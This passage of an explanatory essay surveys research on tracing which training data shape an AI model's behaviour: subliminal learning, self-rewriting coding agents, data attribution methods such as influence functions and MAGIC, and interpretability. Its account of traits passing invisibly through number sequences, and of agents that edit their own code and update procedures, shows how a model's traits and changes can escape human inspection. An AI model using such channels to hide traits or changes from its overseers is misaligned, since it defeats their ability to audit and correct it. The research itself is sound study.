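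The transcripts do not show that the reasoning changed any later model. If it did, the trace would need a step that is absent from the example with A and C, where a fixed limit decided what the system encountered next. In a model like GLM-5.3, the data from a training task might depend on what the model had concluded about training, and an engineer who logged only actions and scores would miss the reason for them.

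A model's behaviour can also influence later models more slowly, because people write about AI systems online and developers train new models on that writing. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) tested whether such writing matters by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, removing discussion of AI from the training data of some and adding artificial documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI to that of others. It concludes that descriptions of AI in training data can be self-fulfilling, for better or worse. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues more generally that the behaviour developers choose for present models will strongly influence later, more powerful ones. If so, a new model's behaviour depends partly on old models that its developers may never have used.

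### Traits that pass through meaningless numbers

In all these cases a person could at least read the text that a model had trained on. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that reading the text may not be enough to tell what a model will learn from it. They instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. They threw out replies that contained anything but numbers, then trained a copy of the original model, the "student", on the rest. The student's training data did not include the instruction about owls. Yet when they asked the student for its favourite animal, it answered "owl" more often than it had before the training.

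They called the effect *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) reports that it also happens when the teacher writes code or step-by-step reasoning, and that it happens mainly when teacher and student start out as the same model.

A search for training data resembling the answer "owl" would find nothing, since the data are all digits. The counterfactual test would do better, because a student trained without the teacher's numbers would not acquire the preference. But the test would identify only thousands of lines of digits. The word "owl" appears in an instruction to another model, and that instruction is not in the student's training data.

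Blank and colleagues offer an explanation of how digits can carry a preference. A language model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called *activations*, and computes its output from them. An instruction such as "You love cats" shifts the activations in roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. Researchers call this shift a *steering vector*, because adding it to a model's activations steers what the model does. The shift makes the teacher talk about cats and also slightly changes which digits it chooses. A student that learns to choose digits the same way acquires a similar shift, and its answers about animals change too.

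When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher but left the instruction in place, the numbers it generated passed on almost nothing. When they undid the shift in the student, more than half of its new behaviour disappeared. This also explains why the transfer sometimes fails. Different models represent cats by different lists of numbers, so a shift that means "cats" in one model may mean nothing in another. In one model, adding the vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not make it favour those animals, and neither did training it on numbers from teachers that favoured them.

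Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, doubt that subliminal learning is robust. LoRA is a method of further training that takes little compute because it leaves a model's existing weights unchanged and trains a much smaller set of added ones. The higher its *rank*, the more weights it adds. Nief and colleagues found that the effect first grows with the rank and then shrinks, and that it disappears when all the model's weights are trained. A preference for cats transferred best at rank 8, and one for eagles at rank 64.

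The effect also depended on the student's standing instructions. In one experiment, the teacher had a preference for wolves, and the student's instructions during training began by identifying it as Qwen, the model's name. The student mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when tested with the same instructions, compared with 8.9% before training. Without the instructions, the figure was 12.9%. Replacing "Qwen" with "Claude" in both training and test raised the share with matching instructions to 75.8%.

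Blank and colleagues agree that in language models the effect occurs only with methods like LoRA. They also found that it failed with plain gradient descent and needed a version that adjusts the step size for each weight separately. So the same file of numbers may or may not pass on a preference for owls or wolves, depending on training settings unrelated to either animal. This makes subliminal learning a less general threat than it first seemed, but harder to predict.

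Cloud and colleagues found their most reliable effects when they trained OpenAI's models through its commercial service. Nief and colleagues point out that OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models, so it is unclear how far the objection about LoRA applies there. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found subliminal learning in all eight new kinds of training task it tested. When the task was writing summaries, a preference for whales was passed on almost every time, but a preference for giraffes never was. These experiments show that the effect is not limited to numbers, but they do not answer Nief and colleagues' objection because they also used LoRA.

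A student model may acquire a different trait from the one its teacher had. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) examined 30 colour preferences and found that a teacher's trait often produces similar traits in the student, sometimes more strongly than the original trait. A teacher that loved one shade of red, for example, might produce a student fond of another. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) found that students of a teacher that hated cats named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of their answers, compared with 42% for students of a teacher that loved cats and 8% for the original model. The students had mostly picked up the topic of cats, not the teacher's feeling about them.

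Amjith and colleagues also connected their students to a program that generates images. When they asked for "My favorite cute creature", the share of pictures showing a cat was 8.9 percentage points higher with a cat student than with the original model, although the student had trained only on two-digit numbers. Someone who noticed the extra cats would be unlikely to look for the cause in that data.

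The cause can still be found, though. Amjith and colleagues devised a method that compares a student's weights with the original model's and lists the words that the change makes more likely. It identified the trait of nearly every student, including traits that never appeared in the pictures. Schrodi and colleagues had earlier removed most of the effect by leaving out of training the few places in the data where teachers with different traits would have chosen different digits. An investigator who has the original model and the teachers can therefore recover much that can't be seen by reading the numbers. An investigator who has only the student and its data is in a worse position, and one who doesn't know that the data came from another model may never start looking.

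### Programs that rewrite themselves

A system can also change its own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a system, the *Gödel machine*. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) explains that it would rewrite its code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Each proof would record the reason for a change, but nobody could make the machine practical because it is almost never possible to prove that a change to an AI system will help.

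*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proofs with tests. The system starts from one *coding agent*, a program that uses a language model to write and run code. At each step the system picks an agent, which reads the logs of its own test results, proposes an improvement and edits its own code to make it. If the new agent works and can still edit code, the system adds it to an archive from which it picks agents for later steps. Otherwise, the system discards it.

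After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks in a test based on real software projects, up from 20%. On a second test, which covered several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had given themselves better tools for viewing and editing files, and had started making several attempts at a task and choosing the best. When Zhang and colleagues had the original agent make all the changes, so that improved agents could not improve their successors, progress soon slowed.

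Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce increasingly complex logic that people cannot interpret. But they never changed the weights of the language models, and the archive records which agent produced which and what each one changed. Anyone can look up when the new editing tool appeared and which agents inherited it. This self-rewriting system therefore has a better history of its code than most neural networks have of their weights.

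The archive is less useful for explaining why a change appeared. Each proposal came from a language model reading test logs, and the archive contains no record of the data that shaped that model. The list of changes also doesn't show how much any one test task mattered. An engineer could remove the task and repeat the run, but a run takes about two weeks, and a different choice at an early step could lead to an entirely different set of agents. One early agent in the archive had many successful descendants, and the best agent's line twice included versions that scored worse than their parents.

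Newer systems change more of themselves, or change themselves more often. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent partly by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while working on a task. The survey also covers Gödel Agent, which uses monkey patching to replace parts of a program in memory while the program runs. The file an engineer later opens may therefore not match the code that ran.

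In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the procedure for choosing agents and keeping the archive was fixed. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* describes Hyperagents, a 2026 system that can also edit the procedure by which it modifies itself. This weakens an assumption made in the rest of the debate, that designers can at least read the procedure that made the system. They can read the version they wrote, and the current version if they have saved it, but a particular change may have been made by a version between the two.

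### Records that nobody kept

Saving every version is often impractical. A model with seven billion weights takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and saving it after each of a million updates would take 14 million gigabytes. Engineers usually keep a few versions and delete the rest. They may also delete logs after a few months. A company that trains on another company's model may never have had that model's records. Z.ai has not disclosed the data specific to GLM-5.3.

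Deleting one person's data can make it harder to trace the effect of another's. Suppose Tom asks the bank to erase his repayment record, and the bank does so but keeps using the model trained on it. His record's effect on the weights remains. An engineer could still run the counterfactual test for Tom, because it needs only the other records. She could no longer run it properly for Ruth, because that would take a model trained on everyone's records except Ruth's, and Tom's is gone. If many borrowers have their records erased, the bank can no longer test anyone else's effect on the old model.

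### Which systems change while people use them

Most large language models do not keep learning from their users, though people often speak as if every AI system did. These models' weights stay the same across conversations until the developer releases a new version. Zweiger and colleagues built SEAL because they regarded such models as "powerful but static", with no mechanism for adapting their weights to new information.

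A chatbot can remember its user's name without changing its weights. Typically, the software stores a note and adds it to the model's input in later conversations. To check whether the note affected an answer, the user can delete it and ask again. Live-SWE-Agent likewise improves by rewriting its tools, which an engineer can open and read. Both systems change during use, but the changes are in words or code, outside the weights.

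*Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) uses the chatbot Tay as a cautionary tale about self-learning systems. Tay quickly turned nasty on a social network, and its makers took it offline. But a chatbot can repeat abuse that people have just typed to it without any change in its weights, so Tay's behaviour alone does not show whether it learned by updating them.

Many other systems change in batches. Developers collect new data, train a new version, test it and replace the old one, much as Z.ai built GLM-5.3 by extending the training methods of GLM-5.2. Each version comes from a finite training run that its developers could in principle record and repeat. Feedback can still occur between versions if one model's decisions or writing end up in the next model's data. Even before anyone uses a model with frozen weights, its developers may therefore be unable to trace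 which data shaped it, because it may have learned from text that earlier models wrote or picked up traits from a teacher model.

Weights that change during use are more common in simpler or more specialised systems. Some spam filters adjust their scores for words whenever a user marks a message as junk. Some systems that recommend videos or choose advertisements update their models within hours or even minutes of people's clicks. The example with C and D fits these recommendation systems best. People can click only on what the system shows them, so one early click can change which videos appear next and therefore which clicks the system learns from.

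## The view that influence can be calculated

Researchers in data attribution treat the influence of data on output as something that can be calculated. A training run is a long calculation whose result depends on the data, much as a total depends on the figures in a column. These researchers ask how the result would change if a piece of data were removed. In their view, the answer exists, and designers lack it only because working it out takes too much computation.

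Attribution methods try to predict the result of the counterfactual test without running it. The test measures the change in an output when someone removes an example and retrains the model. The output can be any number that depends on the model, such as an applicant's score or the error on a test question. A bank with 50,000 past borrowers would need 50,000 training runs to test each record once, and far more to test groups of records.

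### A formula instead of retraining

Statisticians have used such a method, the influence function, since the 1970s, mostly on small datasets. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

If a model has only one weight, its average error on the training data can be plotted against that weight as a valley, with the best value of the weight at the bottom. The slope there is zero because the examples' pulls on the weight cancel out. Some errors would shrink if the weight rose, and others if it fell. Removing one example upsets this balance and moves the bottom of the valley. It moves further if the missing example pulled hard, and less far if the valley is steep-sided.

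The *gradient* of an example's error measures its pull. It is the list of slopes that gradient descent uses, one for each weight. The *Hessian* describes the shape of the valley. It is a table of how quickly each slope changes as each weight moves, so it has an entry for every pair of weights. With n training examples, removing one gives

change in the weights ≈ (1/n) × inverse of the Hessian × gradient of the removed example's error

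Multiplying by the inverse of a table is like dividing by a number. The 1/n appears because each example contributes one nth of the average error. Multiplying each weight's change by the slope of the output for that weight, then adding up the results, gives the effect on the output.

The formula is easiest to check on a model that predicts the same number for everyone. Trained on the values 1, 3 and 8 to minimise half the squared error, the model predicts their mean, 4. The slope of the error on the third example is 4 − 8 = −4. The Hessian is 1, because the slope rises by 1 for each rise of 1 in the prediction. The formula gives the effect of removing 8 as (1/3) × (−4), a fall of about 1.33. Retraining on 1 and 3 actually lowers the prediction by 2, from 4 to 2.

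The estimate is too small because the formula uses the shape of the valley with 8 still in the data. Three examples hold the prediction in place before the removal and only two do afterwards, so the formula divides 4 by 3 when it should divide by 2. The gap shrinks as the data grow. If 300 values have a mean of 4, removing an 8 lowers the mean by 4/299, or 0.01338, and the formula gives 4/300, or 0.01333. (The effect itself has also become tiny, a simple case of attribution decay.)

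Koh and Liang used the formula to find a fault that was hard to see in the weights. They trained a simple model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict who would return to hospital within 30 days. Of the 24 young children in the data, three had returned. Koh and Liang deleted 20 who had not, so three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then misjudged many of the children in the test data. Its weight for being a child did not stand out, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights. But when they calculated each patient's influence on the prediction for one misjudged child, the four children left in the training data had 30 to 40 times the influence of anyone else.

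### What the formula measures in a neural network

The model that predicts a mean has one setting that fits the data best, and training reaches it exactly. Neural networks usually have many settings of the weights that fit the data about equally well, and engineers often stop training before it reaches any of them. The loss is also flat in places, where the curvature is zero and the formula would divide by zero. The usual remedy is *damping*, adding a small constant to the curvature.

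Koh and Liang tested the damped formula on a network that had 2,616 weights and had not finished learning. The formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the results of retraining, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. But they retrained from the weights the network already had instead of from scratch, which makes the test easier.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, started again from the original weights. For five kinds of network trained on handwritten digits, the correlation between formula and retraining ranged from −0.55 to 0.45. They traced most of the disagreement to differences in what each was measuring:

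- A network trained from the start may settle in a different valley, whereas the formula describes a move within the present one.
- Damping favours solutions close to the present weights, and retraining has no such preference.
- A network that stopped early gets better at everything if it trains for longer, and this improvement has nothing to do with the missing example.

The error from extending a slope in a straight line, which caused the difference between 1.33 and 2, mattered much less, as did the shortcuts in the arithmetic.

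Bae and colleagues then found that the formula approximates how a finished network changes when it is trained to do worse on one training example, with penalties for changing its other predictions or moving its weights far. They named this target the *proximal Bregman response function*. For the same five networks, the formula's predictions had correlations between 0.81 and 0.99 with the actual results. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts this target for language models, and *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped formula as the exact influence on this different target.

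Bae and colleagues argue that the new target is good enough for most practical purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. That seems right for an engineer who wants a list of suspicious records to check by hand. It is less useful to a loan applicant who asks whether she would have been approved if the bank had never held a certain record. The formula estimates how the finished model would respond to pressure to unlearn the record, which may be quite different from how a model trained without it would behave.

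### Shortcuts for large models

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with a billion billion entries, which nobody can store, let alone invert. Koh and Liang had earlier avoided writing out the Hessian by calculating only its effect on one list of numbers at a time. For the largest models, researchers simplify further. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compare three common simplifications in *Under the Influence*.

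*Gradient similarity* leaves out the Hessian and gives a training example a high score if training on it would move the weights in much the same direction as training on the output would. This takes little compute, but it can mislead. When Koh and Liang dropped the Hessian from their calculation for a model that told handwritten 1s from 7s, every 7 in the training data seemed to help the model recognise a new 7, even though many of them made it worse at that.

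*TrackStar* compresses the gradients and estimates the curvature from how their entries vary together. *K-FAC* handles each layer separately and treats its curvature as a product of two much smaller tables. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its full curvature table would have a trillion entries, while the two small tables have a million each. Sindlinger and colleagues consider K-FAC the most faithful of the three in theory. In their tests, the top-ranked examples were relevant on average, though not always in the expected way.

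Gradients take up a lot of space because each has as many entries as the model has weights. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that a method called LoRIF has extended this kind of attribution to models with 70 billion weights. The version used in that paper stores 64 numbers for each layer and document, instead of the 1,024 needed for the compressed gradient.

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, train one copy of a finished model to make a text it has written more likely and another copy to make that text less likely. They then look for the training passages on which the two copies' errors differ most. This rests on the hypothesis that training on a passage affects the output about as much as training on the output affects the passage. In a test on four outputs, too few to settle much, they removed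 the top-ranked passages and retrained. The model's error on those outputs rose more than when they removed the passages that other methods had picked.

None of these methods accounts for the order of the training data, but in the one-weight model, that order determined whether example A raised or lowered the final weight.

### Following the training path

Other methods go through the run step by step and calculate how each later step alters an example's effect. For a model with one weight trained by plain gradient descent, the rule is

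effect after a later step ≈ effect before it × (1 − learning rate × curvature)

When B follows A, the learning rate is 0.5 and the curvature is 1, so the rule halves A's effect from 0.5 to 0.25, which is exactly right. With many weights, the curvature is a Hessian that changes at every step, and the rule is only approximate.

The calculation has to match what happened in the training run. Most methods assume plain gradient descent, but engineers train nearly all modern models with AdamW, which adjusts the step for each weight using a running record of past gradients. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, found that this mismatch was the largest source of error that came from misdescribing the run. They derived a version for AdamW and compared its estimates with the results of retraining with one example left out of one step. The correlation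 between the two rose from 0.37 to 0.73 for GPT-2, a small language model, at the highest learning rate they tried, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for a one-billion-weight version of Llama at the lowest learning rate.

Much of the remaining error came from treating nonlinear effects as linear at each step. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps remaining, so the estimates were most accurate for examples near the end of training. An image model trained at a high learning rate reached a correlation of only 0.09, even with the right formula.

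### Asking about one specific model

Some of the apparent error in attribution comes from chance. Suppose a model trained on the same data has an error of 0.3 on a test question with one random start and 0.5 with another, and the two starts are equally likely. The best single prediction is 0.4, which is always wrong by 0.1. Knowing more about the data cannot improve it, because the data are the same in both cases.

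Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, state this as a division of the expected error:

average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + average of (result − average result)²

A better attribution method can reduce the first term on the right, but no method can reduce the last term, which is the scatter between runs.

They keep the starting weights, the order of the data and the random choices during training the same, so that a given set of data always produces the same model and the scatter is zero. The calculation then shows what an example did to this particular model, rather than what it does on average when someone trains a new one. This is more useful to an applicant refused in March, because she is asking about the model that refused her. An engineer who cares about the average can repeat the calculation for several random starts and average the results.

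Ilyas and Engstrom give every training example a multiplier, which is 1 if the example counts normally and 0 if it is absent. They calculate how fast the output changes as each multiplier moves away from 1. This slope, taken through the whole training run, is called a *metagradient*. It is the exact influence function for that run, without damping or an approximation of the Hessian.

The calculation runs backwards from the finished model. With A then B, the output of interest can be the final weight, 1.75. B's step raised the weight from 0.5 to 1.75, so B's slope is 1.25. A's step raised the weight by 0.5, but B's step halves the effect of any earlier change in the weight, so A's slope is 0.25. A real run has thousands of steps and millions of weights, but the procedure is the same. At each step, researchers calculate how much the examples in that batch contributed to the output, then how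 much the output depended on the weights before the step.

MAGIC correctly predicts that removing A would lower the final weight to 1.5 and that removing B would lower it to 0.5. For removing both, it adds the two effects and predicts 0.25, but the weight would stay at 0. Adding individual effects fails when examples interact, as with Ana and Bo, whose identical records each made no difference alone. Any method that gets both of those single removals right and then adds them will predict that removing the pair would change nothing. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (2026) proposes a scheme that includes such interactions for small groups, provided that training responds stably to deletions.

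To go backwards through training, the computer needs the model's state at every step. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, made this practical with an algorithm called REPLAY. It saves a few states and recreates the others when needed by training again from the nearest earlier saved state. The training is deterministic, so repeating it produces exactly the same weights. For a run of 1,000 steps, repeatedly split into ten parts, REPLAY stores roughly 30 states at a time instead of 1,000, but has to run the training about four times. *GUILD* (2026) describes using the same technique on robots to find which of the recorded movements they learned from help them in use.

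### How well the predictions match retraining

The standard test is the *linear datamodeling score*. Researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model, and record the new error on a test question. They repeat this with many random parts, rank the removals by predicted error and by actual error, and calculate the correlation between the two rankings.

Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by removing 1% of the data at a time. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the best earlier method scored 0.25. When they fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a Google language model, on examples of instructions and answers, MAGIC scored 0.97 and earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, while those of the earlier methods were so far off that the researchers had to rescale them to fit on the same graph.

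These results are very strong, but they apply to a particular kind of removal. The scores fell as the researchers removed more of the data, up to 20%, because a slope measured with all the data present is a less accurate guide to a training set that differs a lot from the full one. The test with Gemma covered only the fine-tuning data, not the far larger body of text from which the model had first learned language.

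### Where the slope stops being useful

A metagradient helps only if training is *smooth*, which means roughly that doubling a small change to an example's multiplier should about double the effect on the output. On the ridge of Stein and Raidl's roof, the smallest push determines where the ball ends up, and no slope measured there would predict the effect of a larger push.

Many standard ways of training are not smooth. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to them, the metagradients were often infinite. They then looked for small changes that would make training smoother. For an image model, it helped to widen the network, shrink its final outputs, and rescale its internal signals before the threshold-like functions instead of after. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the best ones.

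So the sensitivity that makes learning hard to foresee depends partly on design, which counts against the idea that it is inherent to learning. But designers have to make these changes before training, or they may be unable to use MAGIC on the model they have. Ilyas and Engstrom also offer a workaround in which designers calculate influence only after the first few hundred training steps, though the data from those steps then get no score.

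In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a full training run from random weights. They trained a language model with 86 million weights on a mixture of web text and arithmetic. As the calculation worked backwards through training, the numbers in it grew by 0.4 to 0.5% at every step. Over 30,518 steps they grew by a factor of more than 10^52, and nearly 45% of the scores were infinite or undefined. Capping the growth gave finite scores, but these hardly predicted the results of retraining, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.22. A stronger form of damping during training stopped the model from learning arithmetic at all.

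The method worked over short stretches of training. Lee and colleagues calculated influence over 100 steps at four points in the training of a larger model, with 152 million weights, and the scores reached 0.86 or higher. But they could learn almost nothing from one run's ranking of text passages about a run with a different random start. The kind of data that mattered did recur across runs, with worked examples and simple sums making up far more than their share of the passages with the strongest effects, both helpful and harmful.

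Lee and colleagues' full-run test used only 12 removals for each of two random starts, so the exact correlations are uncertain. Still, the failure is a problem for the claim that cost is the only obstacle, because more computing power would not have fixed those scores. It would have made actual retraining possible, which still gives the right answer for any group of data that someone chooses to test. The evidence that influence can be calculated is very good for fine-tuning and other short runs, but nobody has shown the same for the whole training of a large language model.

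### The price of an answer

MAGIC takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and it has to start again for each output. On CIFAR-10, Ilyas and Engstrom needed only 15 minutes on one graphics processor to trace one prediction. Earlier methods took at least 20 times as long for a single prediction, but they can reuse most of their work for the next. If a model cost $10 million to train, tracing each of its answers with MAGIC would cost $30 million to $50 million.

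*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed to trace many outputs. Its method relies on the fact that a backward pass can start from a blend of outputs as easily as from one. If a bank blends two applicants' scores half and half, the pass returns the average of their two lists of influences. That average doesn't show which influence belongs to which applicant. But if the bank's 500 refusals depend on past borrowers in similar ways, a few dozen well-chosen blends capture much of the pattern, and the bank can estimate each applicant's list from them. The estimate also needs information from an extra forward pass through training for each blend.

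SPELL, their method for predicting the results of retraining, uses measurements from earlier passes to choose each new blend. The table gives its linear datamodeling scores for 500 outputs, with 1% of the data removed. The image model is a network trained on CIFAR-10, and the language model has 92 million weights and was fine-tuned on short stories.

| Backward passes | Image model | Language model |
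|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC, one for each output) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With 50 passes, a tenth of the full number, SPELL keeps a little under two fifths of MAGIC's accuracy. Using those passes on 50 individual outputs and estimating the rest from them did worse, scoring 0.22 and 0.27. An applicant who wants a reliable answer about her own refusal would still need a separate pass for it. A second method, MAGE, is meant to estimate the table of influences itself. With 100 passes, its estimate came within about 16% for the image model, but it scored only 0.34 at predicting the results of retraining, because outputs with large influences dominate the first measure, while the second counts every output equally.

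### What has to be on file

The methods differ a good deal in the records they need.

| Method | What it estimates | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function, TrackStar, K-FAC | How the finished model would respond to a push against one example | Final weights and training data |
| Gradient similarity | Whether an example and an output pull the weights the same way | Final weights and training data |
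| Following the training path | The effect of leaving an example out of one step | The data in order, the settings at each step, and the states of the model along the way |
| MAGIC | The effect of removing examples from one specific run | Everything needed to repeat the run exactly |

For MAGIC, "everything" means the starting weights, the data in their original order, the learning rate at each step, the code, and every random choice, such as how the software cropped each photograph. Engineers do not have to save every version of the weights, because REPLAY can rebuild them from the data, the instructions for the run and a few saved states. The rebuilding has to be exact, but graphics processors can round the same sum differently from one run to the next. Deng and colleagues found that these errors were small in their experiments.

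A gap in the data is more serious: once the bank has erased Tom's record, nobody can repeat the run exactly.

Even a perfect file covers only the data the system actually received. In the example with C and D, MAGIC would therefore give A an influence of 0.125 and leave out the much larger effect of the feedback.

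## The view that the trained model should be made readable

A bank that has lost half its training records still has the trained model, so its engineers can read every weight and run the model on any application. Many researchers therefore set the training data aside and try to explain what the model does. They want to reduce what Søgaard calls inference opacity.

Researchers disagree about how to make a trained model readable. *Post hoc explanation* leaves the model as it is and fits a simpler account to its outputs. *Mechanistic interpretability* examines the network's internal parts to find out how it computes those outputs. Other researchers think it is a mistake to explain an unreadable model, and want designers to build models that people can read from the start.

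### Explanations from the outside

Suppose a bank's model multiplies an applicant's income by her years at her current address, but nobody at the bank knows this. An applicant with an income of 2 and 3 years at her address gets a score of 6.

One popular method, LIME, makes many changes to her details, records the new scores and fits a straight-line formula to them, in which the smallest changes count most. For her it would find roughly

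score ≈ 6 + 3 × (income − 2) + 2 × (years − 3)

so income seems to matter more than years. Another method, SHAP, explains how her score differs from an average one. Say a typical applicant has an income of 1 and one year at the address, and so a score of 1. SHAP divides the difference of 5 between her two details much as Data Shapley divides credit between training examples, by averaging over the possible orders. If her income changes first, it adds 1 and the years then add 4. If the years change first, they add 2 and income then adds 3. Income gets 2 on average and years get 3, so now years seem to matter more.

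Both methods worked correctly. LIME describes the effect of small changes to her application, while SHAP compares her with other people. But LIME's formula would give the typical applicant a score of −1, and someone who saw only these results would not learn that the model multiplies.

For images, a *saliency map* highlights the areas that most influenced the output. A doctor can see that a model responded to a patch of the left lung, but not what the model detected there.

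Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanation in medicine but also collect the evidence against it. Some methods have produced reassuring explanations for untrained networks. In one study, uninformative placebo explanations produced about as much trust as real ones. Other experiments found that explanations made people more likely to accept a computer's answer without checking it, or that people working with an AI system did worse with explanations than without.

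Another weakness is that many methods measure how much a word matters by replacing it with a blank or a random word. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* points out that such input may never have appeared in the model's training data. The model's response may then mostly reflect how it handles unfamiliar text rather than how much the word matters.

Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can be useful without copying the model's reasoning. Human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on them anyway. In a study by Julian Senoner and colleagues, radiologists who saw saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw only the model's answers. They were also more likely to follow the model when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. Xinru Wang and Ming Yin found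 that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input. To reduce blind trust, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors wait thirty seconds, or commit to their own judgement, before they see the model's answer.

These are decent reasons to give a radiologist a saliency map, although it is still unclear when the map helps. They are weaker reasons to give one to an engineer who suspects the training data. Hatherley and colleagues grant that post hoc explanations may fail to reveal when a model relies on an accidental pattern, and the weather in the tank photographs was such a pattern.

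### Looking inside the network

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for *features*, patterns of activity inside a network that stand for something recognisable, and for *circuits*, groups of features that work together on a task. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how one of the company's Claude models completes the phrase "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

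They first trained a second network to imitate part of the model, using units called features that mostly respond to one recognisable thing each. Then they ran the phrase through it, noted which features became active, and calculated how much each one contributed to later ones. Features for Dallas and for "state" activated features for Texas. Features for "capital" activated others that made the model more likely to name a capital city. The Texas features and the capital-city features together raised the probability of "Austin". The Dallas features also contributed to "Austin" more directly, without going through the Texas features.

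This was still a hypothesis about the original model, because an imitation can reach the same answer through different steps. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original and replaced them with California's, and the model answered "Sacramento".

That experiment is much stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the explanation correctly predicted what the model would do after a change to its insides. But it was one of the successes, and Lindsey and colleagues said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the phrases they tried. The circuit also contains no information about which documents taught the model that Dallas is in Texas.

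### Whether single neurons are already readable

Lindsey and colleagues trained a second network because most researchers had given up on interpreting the original network's individual units, called *neurons*. One neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was *superposition*, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same neuron when they won't interfere with each other. If so, researchers have to separate the concepts before studying them. They usually do this with a *sparse autoencoder*, another network that rewrites the activity of many neurons as a short list of features. But sparse autoencoders trained from different random starts find different features in the same model, so it is doubtful that they always find the ones the model itself uses.

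In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had not needed to take this detour. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, helped find the original evidence for superposition in the image model InceptionV1, and now thinks he and his colleagues misread it. The model's last layer had almost no readable neurons. After some ordinary improvements to the design, with the same training data and the same number of weights, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

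Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative activity separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. In Cammarata's account, many neurons that seem to mix unrelated things developed new functions out of earlier ones during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

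Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis and admits that the percentage depends on what counts as a single job. Someone who sees only the finished neuron might well call "iy" and "do it yourself" unrelated.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar view at Anthropic by looking at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, a password-cracking program called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This figure supports Cammarata's less than it may seem to, because it would not count a neuron that contributed unrelated concepts on different occasions.

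Shone and Dunlap also found that facts are spread across many neurons. They usually had to change many of them before a model got a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

Cammarata's colleagues put neuron descriptions to a harder test in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They had AI agents write a short description of each neuron they studied in a newer Qwen model, then asked another model to predict the neuron's behaviour from the description alone. That model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text makes this fairly easy. More impressively, when the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its activity with values guessed from the description, they undid 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

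They also found that few neurons matter at any moment. When they silenced the weakest 92.2% of the activations they measured, the model's error rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated that last measurement on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in error. Larger models needed a smaller *share* of their neurons but a larger *number*. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number needed for each token (a word or piece of a word) rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. In Tigges and colleagues' own model, part of the network had stayed switched on throughout their test. Counting that part, the share of neurons they kept was about 18% rather than 7.8%.

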